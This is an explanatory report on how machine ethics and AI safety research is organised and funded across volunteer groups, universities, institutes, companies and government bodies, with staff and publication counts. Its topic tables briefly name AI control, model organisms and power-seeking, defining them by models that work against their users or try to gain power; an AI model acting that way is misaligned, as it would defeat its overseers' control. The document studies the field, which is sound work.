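# How research on machine ethics and AI safety is organised: volunteer communities, universities and companies

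## Who does this research, and what distinguishes the forms of organisation

Volunteers, university groups, independent institutes, AI companies and government bodies all research how to make machines behave ethically and safely, a field mainly called machine ethics or AI safety. Some researchers give their spare time, some hold university posts, and some are paid by the company whose product they are testing. These differences affect which questions they study, how fast they work, how freely they can pursue a question for its own sake, and who checks their findings.

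### Machine ethics and AI safety

Machine ethics is research on building machines that take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection of essays by philosophers and AI researchers, Anderson and Anderson distinguish it from ethics for the people who use machines. A person who steers a vacuum cleaner around a room is responsible for what it does, but a robot vacuum moves around with nobody there to decide for it. The Andersons argue that the more such machines do unattended, the more they need ethical principles of their own, or a procedure for finding them.

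Researchers disagree about how much ethical reasoning a machine needs to do itself. The philosopher James Moor, in the same volume, calls a cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or the customer an "implicit ethical agent", because its designers did the ethical thinking and the machine only stays within their constraints. An "explicit ethical agent" would represent its situation, work out its possible actions, and assess them by some ethical theory, roughly as a chess program assesses moves. Susan Leigh Anderson regards the explicit kind as the goal of the field, since only such a machine could justify its behaviour by citing a principle. She would begin with programs that only advise people, and some other contributors do not want machines to make ethical decisions at all.

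AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Safety work need not involve machines that reason about ethics. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Conversely, a care robot could reason well about its duties and still injure someone because it misinterpreted its camera images. Machine ethics and AI safety overlap in alignment, where researchers try to give a system values or principles that govern what it does.

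AI safety has no authoritative definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps research from article databases, wrote its own. In *How we define AI safety*, ETO acknowledges that its definition is broad. It covers any research directly aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness to corrupted inputs, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring. A paper on methods for making AI systems adhere to utilitarian values would probably count as safety research, while a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the better theory would not. The definition therefore includes much of machine ethics but excludes its philosophical half. Other people want a much narrower definition. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024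 that some in the field objected when "AI safety" grew beyond existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) to cover matters such as bias, while others welcomed the change.

AI ethics, which is easy to confuse with machine ethics, studies the harm that AI systems and their makers do to people now, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that AI safety and AI ethics have largely separate literatures. They measured homophily, the tendency of links in a network to stay within one group, at 83.1%.

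### Five forms of organisation

Volunteer communities are open to anyone, and their members are mostly unpaid and choose their own tasks. A well-known example is EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online chat group. University groups typically consist of a professor, students and a few staff, though some are larger centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Independent institutes are research nonprofits outside universities and companies, and most rely on donations. They include Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell advanced models and employ their own safety researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest government body doing technical research in this field.

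Four questions distinguish these forms fairly well: who chooses the topic, who pays, who decides on publication, and who controls the models and computing power. Publication decisions matter because outsiders cannot check unpublished results. Control over models and computing power is more specific to this field. A researcher who can only send questions to a model sees only its answers. To examine the computations behind an answer, a researcher needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training. To find out whether a different training method would have produced a safer model, a researcher must be able to pay for a training run. The usual answers to the four questions are given below, though individual groups depart from them.

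| Form | Who chooses the topic | Who pays | Who controls the models and computing power | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer community | Each member | Mostly nobody; members give their time, sometimes with small grants or donated computing | Members use openly released models and whatever computing they can rent, borrow or get as a gift | The members who did the work |
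| University group | The professor, within what grants allow; students in part | The university, public research agencies, foundations, sometimes companies | The university runs modest computing clusters; companies control access to the most advanced models | The researchers; journals and conferences decide only on formal acceptance |
| Independent institute | The director and staff, within what donors will support | Foundations and individual donors, sometimes clients | The institute rents computing; companies control access to the most advanced models | The institute, within any agreement it has signed with a company |
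| AI company | Managers, who leave researchers more or less room | Customers and investors | The company | The company |
| Government body | Officials, within a mandate from ministers or the legislature | Taxpayers | The state supplies computing; companies mostly grant access to unreleased models by agreement | The agency, within secrecy rules and its agreements with companies |

Real organisations do not always fit these categories. Start-ups such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), have investors, as AI companies do, but do not own a leading model. Researchers also often work across organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey of papers at the three biggest machine-learning conferences, tried to attribute each safety paper to the organisation that led it. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior researchers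 with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48, and Google DeepMind led 42. When the survey instead counted every paper with any DeepMind affiliation, DeepMind's total was 107. Company researchers evidently co-author and mentor a lot of work led by others, which makes it hard to tell who chose the topic.

### How the forms appeared

The first of these organisations was an independent institute, the Singularity Institute, which started in 2000 with the aim of creating a "friendly" AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* recounts that it shifted towards reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the early groups.

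Machine ethics developed separately, in universities. The list of projects on the Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, begins with a 2004 workshop paper on a program called Jeremy. A symposium on machine ethics followed in 2005 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. The people now listed on the site come from five universities and a Max Planck institute, and none is listed with a company.

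The symposium was also an early case of the two fields failing to engage with each other. Its reviewers rejected a paper on superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, although the organisers invited him to bring a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the reviewing was poor. He also objected that all but one of the papers on implementing machine ethics relied on logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Disappointment may have coloured his account, but he looks right on the technical point, since reinforcement learning later became central to how companies train their models.

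Also in 2005, Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. CHAI followed at Berkeley in 2016. AI safety and AI ethics became established fields around that time; *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates this to the mid-2010s and connects it with the wider practical use of AI systems. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists safety organisations with their founding years and estimated staff. Of its roughly seventy technical organisations, only five were founded before 2016, which supports this dating.

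Company safety teams are harder to date, because a company may not have hired people to work on safety in the year it was founded. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI around the start of 2016 and Anthropic in 2021. Governments came last, with the UK and the United States each setting up an AI safety institute in 2023 (both since renamed) and the European AI Office following in 2024.

### How many people, how many papers

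McAleese estimates that 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, with about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. An earlier version of the 2025 analysis gave 620 technical FTEs, a figure that still circulates. McAleese corrected it after a reader noticed that the list included Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 FTEs and again with 40. The corrected list includes Apart once, with 30.

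Sorting his rows by type of employer shows roughly where these people work. About 131 are in university groups, 90 in the four large AI companies on the list (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and 51 in British government bodies, 50 of them at the AI Security Institute, the largest single entry. The remaining 332, more than half the total, are in independent institutes, training programmes and start-ups, apart from a few who work alone. Volunteers hardly appear because this is a count of staff.

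These figures are rough estimates. McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess. A member of CHAI told him that his figure of 10 for the centre should be nearer 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with his 30. A third pointed out that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that he was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100%. If that is right, the 2025 figure would be between about 900 and 1,200.

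ETO counts articles and arrives at very different figures. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 safety-related articles for 2017 to 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, with annual output up 312% over the period and safety making up about 2% of all AI research. The newest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024 and give no world total, but American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21%, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. Eight of the ten most productive organisations are universities or academies, and Carnegie Mellon ranks first with 646 articles.

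McAleese counts 600 people who work at organisations devoted to safety, while ETO's 56,000 articles include any on a relevant subject, whoever wrote them. A statistician outside those organisations who publishes one paper on noisy sensor data adds to ETO's total but not to McAleese's.

How papers are classified also depends heavily on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller had a language model sort papers into safety and ethics, using a broad definition of safety. When *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 1,882 of their "safety" papers under a stricter scheme, only 27.3% kept that label, while 31.0% moved to "reliability" and 32.1% to general machine learning. The two schemes agreed on 81.1% of the papers labelled "ethics", so they differ mainly over what counts as safety.

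### Does indirect work count?

Whether the small number or the large one better describes the effort depends on how much a safety problem gains from people who are working on something else. Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that it gains a lot, and that academia's contribution therefore looks large. He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and asked what share of their work bears on the long-term problem of controlling very advanced systems. His formula for that share was

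relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work aimed at making systems more capable, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, such as making a vision system robust to noise, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, so that five academics doing adjacent work counted as much as one person working on the problem directly. After this discount, the estimate for academia was still of the same order of magnitude as that for the dedicated organisations.

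With today's figure of 90,000 academics and the 80% discount, a relevant share of only 3.4% is enough to equal McAleese's 604 FTEs, if each academic counts as one full-time researcher. But the discount is a guess, and one person who replied to Leech would not have been surprised by 98%. At that discount, the relevant share would have to be about a third, which is hard to believe.

The critics had reasons for a steep discount. One thought that alignment needs focused attention, that people working towards other goals will mostly miss the core problems, and that the dedicated groups had done around 70% of the work by value. Another argued that formal methods, which prove that a program meets its specification, are of little use for alignment as long as nobody can write a specification of "does not manipulate us", and that the people improving the proofs are not working on that. Leech's own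 spot check also gave his case little support. He listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone that he thought were more significant. He later decided that his numbers were wrong, though he considered his argument sound.

A newer survey, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, counts only papers whose main subject is safety in a fairly narrow sense, and classes bias, truthfulness and general reliability separately. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of this year's three conferences still to come. The survey could check the full text of 954 of the 2026 papers, and it tied only 150 of them to a known safety organisation or funder. It probably missed some ties, about a tenth of affiliations by its own estimate, but most of the papers would still have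 no known tie if these were included. Most of the growth now comes from researchers outside the dedicated groups, and since their papers are about safety, Leech's critics can no longer dismiss them as by-products of other work.

The evidence better supports the critics' worry about core problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Only 9 are on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, and 5 are on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Part of the gap arises because much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts that a conference count leaves out. Still, a large number of academics is little evidence that any of them are working on the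 question that most needs an answer.

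## What open volunteer communities can and cannot do

People often call volunteer research "open", which can mean that anyone may take part, that members work unpaid, or that outsiders can read and reuse the results. A group can have one of these features without the others. BigScience, for example, released a large language model but coordinated its work in an invitation-only chat group. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, contrast this with their own group, which came close to having all three features in its first two years.

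Volunteers can also take part in research without deciding what it studies. Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors how a driverless car should resolve moral dilemmas, such as whom to spare in a crash. Awad, who led its design in 2016, writes in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that more than four million people have used it, contributing judgements on 70 million dilemmas. That is about 17 unpaid judgements per visitor. But the visitors were volunteers only in the sense that survey respondents are, because a university team decided what the site would measure.

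The Open Roboethics Initiative worked in a similar way on a much smaller scale. Its founders, Canadian and Italian researchers mostly at the University of British Columbia, did not think that robotics experts knew how a robot should act in every ethical dilemma, so they ran online polls. In one, two thirds of respondents said a self-driving car should kill a child in the road rather than its own passenger. Motherboard's *Will Robots Be Able to Help Us Die?* reported that some polls had too few participants and that the group struggled to find funding. Answering a poll takes as little effort as judging a crash on Moral Machine, so an easy task is not enough to attract many participants.

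### How a volunteer project runs

EleutherAI works on Discord, a chat platform. As Phang and colleagues describe it, a project there usually starts when a member reads a new paper, or has a question left over from an earlier project, and tries a first experiment alone. If the result looks promising, the member recruits others in the public channels. Once the plan is clear, the team can ask for a share of the group's computing power and its own channel. Almost all discussion is in text that anyone can search, so newcomers can catch up on their own, and people who drop by can spot a bug or suggest a fix. At the end, the team announces the result to the whole server.

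EleutherAI had no formal membership, so leaving was even easier than joining. Phang and colleagues report that people who began with enthusiasm drifted away or delivered work late or not at all, which slowed projects down.

AI Safety Camp, an online part-time programme, follows the same steps with more structure. For its January to April 2026 round, it invited people with some research experience to propose projects, helped them plan, and let each project lead choose a team from the applicants. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 projects, whose members are all expected to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Entry is therefore less open than at EleutherAI, and it is harder to leave unnoticed.

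Working in public also has drawbacks. A better-funded laboratory can take an idea from an open channel and publish it first, and EleutherAI sometimes had to cite its own tweets to show that it had the idea first. It considered the possible harms of its main releases but could not screen every conversation in the same way. Phang and colleagues thought working in public was worth these drawbacks, but they were describing their own group and had no similar closed group to compare it with.

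### Why people contribute, and which tasks divide well

Economists and legal scholars studied the same puzzle in open-source software, where programmers give away work they could sell. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that contributors gain recognition from their peers and a public record that helps them find jobs. Both rewards are larger when peers and employers can see the work and when it reveals something about the contributor's talent. In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), Yochai Benkler used the term "commons-based peer production" for work that people coordinate without managers or market prices. He argued that it suits tasks that split into parts people can do independently, as long as some parts are small enough for people with little time and combining the parts takes little effort.

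The Pile, EleutherAI's first big product, met these conditions well. It is an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and one volunteer could gather and clean one source without waiting for anyone else. In EleutherAI's account of its first year, a web developer recalls joining out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post, then spending the next month scraping and processing data. Another member joined because he resented not having access to OpenAI's GPT-3, and later credited friends from the group with helping him find his first stable job. Lerner and Tirole's career motive was present, but these accounts suggest that fun and boredom during the pandemic mattered at least as much.

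Training a large model is much harder to divide among volunteers, because it takes a single big cluster of chips and code that works as a whole. EleutherAI had to borrow the chips, at first from Google's TPU Research Cloud. Later, the cloud company CoreWeave promised processors on condition that the group thank it prominently, publish the finished model and make a smaller version easier to run. A global chip shortage then stalled the project. The group had set out to reproduce GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but the model it released in February 2022 had 20 billion. It was still the largest publicly available English language model at the time.

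The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had a much worse experience with volunteers. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002, and in 2010 it was looking for people to proofread, translate web pages, make videos and organise monthly dinner parties. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, newly hired as a researcher, published *Call for Personal Volunteers*, a post asking volunteers to email him for tasks. One reader suspected that this put off people who would have done the work, since they might not want to commit before seeing the tasks.

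Muehlhauser soon gave up assigning tasks. In *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*, posted under the name lukeprog, he explained that volunteers who agreed to do something very rarely did it, so he listed tasks for anyone to pick from instead. They included translating the Singularity Institute's FAQ and finding out how much the US government had spent on machine ethics. A few readers offered to translate or proofread. By late 2012 the institute was advertising for remote researchers at $14 an hour, for at least 20 hours a week.

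Most of Muehlhauser's tasks were small and independent, so Benkler's conditions do not explain the failure. Lerner and Tirole's argument explains it better, because an employer learns very little about a volunteer from a translated FAQ but a lot from a working language model with the volunteer's name on it. EleutherAI's members had also chosen their own projects, while the institute's volunteers were doing tasks set by others. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, and they may not be representative, since EleutherAI is famous partly because it succeeded and chat groups that failed rarely write retrospectives.

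The institute gained more from volunteers when it let them write about what interested them. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky became one of its writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong as a successor that a whole community could write for. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, many participants in the institute's visiting fellows programme first found it through LessWrong. The site is still one of the main places where people publish informal work on AI safety, and people review such work on its offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

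### How much work spare time adds up to

The number of volunteers is a poor measure of how much research they do. Suppose 40 people each give 5 hours a week. That makes 200 hours, or 5 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 40 hours each. If everyone spends 2 of their 5 hours on meetings, messages and catching up on the past week's changes, 120 hours are left for research, or 3 FTEs. If half the volunteers then leave, 60 research hours remain, or 1.5 FTEs.

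In this example, coordination takes 2 of each person's 5 hours. If it still took 2 hours from someone who gave 10, a few committed volunteers could get more done than a larger group giving the same total hours. This is a good argument for a minimum time commitment like AI Safety Camp's.

Documented dropout is lower than in the invented example, at least in short programmes. EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research, which had no budget, drew more than 500 applicants in 2025. The organisers accepted 142, of whom 99 were still active at the end, and two of the twelve projects stopped after the first week. EleutherAI called this retention rate surprisingly decent and expected a lower one the next year. Dropout was lower still at one site of a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, where 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogota hub of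 Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Projects that last a year probably lose many more people.

EleutherAI's history supports that guess. Its members wrote 28 papers in about 18 months, but many of the core people left for jobs or started their own organisations. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, started the alignment company Conjecture. In early 2023 the group became a nonprofit institute because, according to its paper *The View from 30,000 Feet*, most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time.

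EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it has published more than 200 papers. Anyone can still join its server, but the group asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe. In *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, Herschander reported in 2025 that EleutherAI's leaders had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, over 30 times the annual budget, if they gave up its nonprofit status.

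Even a volunteer programme needs somebody to run it, which is hard to do in spare time. AI Safety Camp had received grants funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. This also froze a year's salary for three staff. One had to leave, and AI Safety Camp said the other two would run one more edition as volunteers. That edition had 130 participants in 26 projects. The two organisers were living on savings, and AI Safety Camp warned that the programme would probably end if they left.

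### What camps and hackathons produce

Short programmes produce some research, but their organisers mostly justify them by the researchers they bring into the field. AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to study how well it does this. The resulting *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) traced 101 participants from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

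From this, Arb estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. The full range was $6,000 to $60,000. The small numbers are one reason to be cautious about these estimates. Another is that the camp paid for the study, and Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech is an alumnus whom the report presents as a typical success. Arb also did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

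The cost estimate also leaves out the participants' time. At ten hours a week for three months, each gives about 130 hours. If the camp gains one new researcher for every 10 to 20 participants, that is 1,300 to 2,600 unpaid hours per new researcher, or about 8 to 16 months of full-time work. Those hours also go into projects and teach people something, but counting them makes the programme look more expensive.

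Apart Research is more selective, although almost anyone can enter its weekend hackathons. It invites promising teams to develop their ideas for four to six weeks, then takes the best of them into a fellowship of four to six months. JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 research reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 people placed in jobs or other positions. About one participant in fifty became a fellow, and roughly one in 170 got a placement that Apart knows of. These are Apart's own figures, from an appeal for donations, and it admits that it has not tracked local participants well.

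According to the same appeal, Apart has about four full-time staff. McAleese's count is 30, but he may have included fellows or guessed too high.

Hackathons suit work that divides easily, such as writing test tasks. METR used Apart to get hundreds of these written while also looking for people to hire. An idea that needs months of thought is a poor fit for a 48-hour event, which is presumably why Apart added the later stages. Apart's most successful paper, which tested whether chatbots use manipulative design tricks, was among the about 1.8% of submissions selected for a talk at a leading conference in 2025.

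### Are volunteers the freest researchers?

Volunteer communities are arguably free to choose their own topics, because they have no employer to forbid one. The range of projects in the ninth AI Safety Camp, from the mathematical theory of agents to copyright litigation, gives this some support. In January 2026, Ellen wrote in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that the organisers wanted to incubate projects on slowing down AI development, which an AI company is unlikely to pay its staff to do.

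Freedom to choose topics also means that volunteers may work on something other than safety. EleutherAI's summer programme led to at least four workshop papers. One was about reducing false statements by language models, and another was about how poorly models that process images handle spatial relationships. Two others were about continuing piano pieces and compressing audio.

Volunteers can choose any topic, but they still need an income. For the 11th camp, the organisers wanted to offer $1,000 to each team member who needed it and $1,500 to each project lead, so that young researchers would not have to take side jobs. AI Safety Camp estimated that a camp with these stipends would cost $300,000. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's page for the appeal, shows that it raised $45,115, enough to organise about 25 projects but far too little for the stipends. The freedom to choose a topic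 is mostly limited to people with savings or an undemanding job, though grants to individuals help a few others.

Computing power limits the choice of topic more directly. Apart gives each hackathon team $400 worth, and the 12th camp planned up to $1,000 per project for computing and other tools. That is enough to send a model many questions or to study a small one, but not to train a large one. EleutherAI got round this limit with donations, but while CoreWeave owned the chips, EleutherAI's biggest project progressed only as fast as CoreWeave could obtain them.

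The wish to be hired is harder to measure. Arb asked camp alumni whether they had listed their camp project on later applications, and 14 of the 20 who answered had. A volunteer who plans to do this has a reason to choose a topic that employers recognise, and the employers with the most money are AI companies. This follows from Lerner and Tirole's argument, but no study has compared the topics of volunteers who want a job in the field with those of volunteers who do not. Most people may simply want to work on what the companies work on. For now, the claim that volunteers are the freest researchers seems right for questions that need little money and can be studied in spare time, and doubtful for the rest.

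### From volunteer to employee

Many volunteers want a job in the field, and fellowships are the usual next step. One participant in EleutherAI's summer programme went straight to the MATS fellowship. He thought he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI" without the programme.

Unlike an open volunteer community, MATS is selective and funds its participants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers. MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. Applicants choose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors rank them, so a fellow's topic has to be one that a mentor wants to supervise. The mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, independent institutes and the UK's AI Security Institute. A fellow has less choice of topic than a volunteer but gets more time,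 computing power and supervision.

MATS reports that 446 fellows have taken part over four years, that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. Its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which received 123 replies, does not reliably show how many work for AI companies. For the most recent cohort, MATS puts 94% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or somebody coded the answers wrongly. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

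The answers about how the programme had helped are more usable. Thirty-two respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Three of these four benefits concern getting hired, as one would expect of a programme that leads from unpaid to paid work.

Some alumni take jobs that few people would call safety research. An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, listed three alumni as working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. The three are a small share of the alumni, and at least one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining.

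## How the employer shapes the choice of research questions

People who distrust safety research by AI companies usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. AI companies gain more from some kinds of safety research than from others.
2. They assign their researchers to the kinds they gain from.
3. They employ much of the field.
4. So the field mostly studies what AI companies gain from.

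Some of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* share the worry, and one said that companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust. The premise about employment is the weakest, but companies also influence people they do not employ, so the conclusion could still be partly true.

### What companies gain from safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three incentives for a company to do a given kind of safety research. The first is reputation, since a company that people consider safe attracts staff and customers more easily. The second is regulation, because research can help a company comply with existing or expected rules. The third is usefulness, as some safety research also improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate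 a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask.

The same incentives can discourage research. A company that builds a model organism, a model deliberately made to misbehave, may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for stricter rules. If its product later misbehaves in the same way, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent, because it knew of the danger. When AI systems cause harm by interacting with each other, nobody may know whose system to blame. That weakens a company's reputational and regulatory incentives to work on multi-agent safety, the study of such harm, though the company would still like its agents to cooperate well.

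In some cases, a company's interests could either encourage or discourage useful safety research. Interpretability research helps a company that must explain its model's decisions, but it could also lead to earlier rules requiring such explanations. Companies have good reasons to develop safety tests, including the chance to shape what regulators will accept, but they also have reasons to make the tests too easy.

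This analysis makes it plausible that companies gain more from some topics than others, but it consists of informed guesses about motives. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of founders and staff, although all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They thought it unclear how such values would affect the choice of topic.

*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined what four AI developers wrote about responsible AI and concluded that the developers paid more attention to legal requirements than to matters such as accountability and explainability. But what a company writes about is a poor guide to what its researchers study. Interpretability, which is close to explainability, was the second most common topic in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers.

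### What company researchers publish

For that count, Delaney and colleagues collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and they searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
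|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal computations into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts by models to gain power | 3 | 4% |
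| Honest AI | Make models report what they "believe" | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build AI that is safe for reasons one can state or prove | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Create misbehaving models to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Use models safely even if they work against their users | 0 | 0% |

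Given the incentives, the large share of papers on human feedback is unsurprising. The interpretability papers are harder to explain this way, since few customers notice interpretability and it benefits the product only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of them, 12 of 17 according to a passage that apparently predates the final total of 19. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's interest may come from its history and values. If so, commercial gain would explain rather little of the work on interpretability, the second-largest category.

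The zeros are also weak evidence. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it built Melting Pot, a set of scenarios for testing whether AI systems cooperate. The count missed these papers because, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right search terms. On control, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the idea. If nearly everybody neglects a topic, its absence from company papers is not evidence about companies in particular.

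Measuring the employer's influence requires a comparison group. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025, they used a keyword search and then a language model to select 1,178 on safety and reliability. They assigned 795 to the universities and 383 to the companies. For most comparisons they counted fractions of papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

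Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. Company work on ethics and bias has dwindled, and according to the team, only academic researchers now study these topics. This is the best evidence that companies choose different topics from universities. However, both gave similar attention to AI systems in use. When the team had two language models sort the testing papers, only about 15 to 35% dealt substantively with such systems, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities.

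### High-stakes topics

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes topics that come up once people use an AI system, such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. Among all generative AI papers in the data, not just those on safety, these topics appeared in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). A difference of two percentage points hardly proves that employers determine topics, but combining the topics hides larger differences on some of them. The table below shows the shares for the five largest topics, calculated from the published counts.

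| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities did, and well under half the share to medical use and to misinformation. A chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, so companies' incentive to make useful products explains the accuracy figure quite well. It does not explain why universities paid no more attention than companies to persuasion and flattery. The company counts are tiny, and the keywords were crude. For example, the medical search looked for hospitals, clinicians and health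 insurance, and would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses.

The wider classification also has problems. A language model gave each paper a single label based on its title and abstract, and Strauss and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the labels. The model put several papers on flattery under alignment. Such labels also depend heavily on the definition of safety, as *Whose Safety?* showed.

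A company may also work on a topic without publishing papers about it. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, although companies describe much of their testing there. DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its results from competitors. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay secret because it could help attackers.

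Research on AI in general shows a similar difference between employers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that universities typically lean towards theory, efficiency and robustness, while companies lean towards applications, such as code generation at Microsoft and machine translation at Google. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier studies that found AI research narrowing to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. These findings make it more plausible that companies steer safety research towards what they can use, though neither paper looked at safety separately.

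### Did the neglected topics stay neglected?

Delaney and colleagues also made tentative forecasts based on these incentives. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, but not to become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design.

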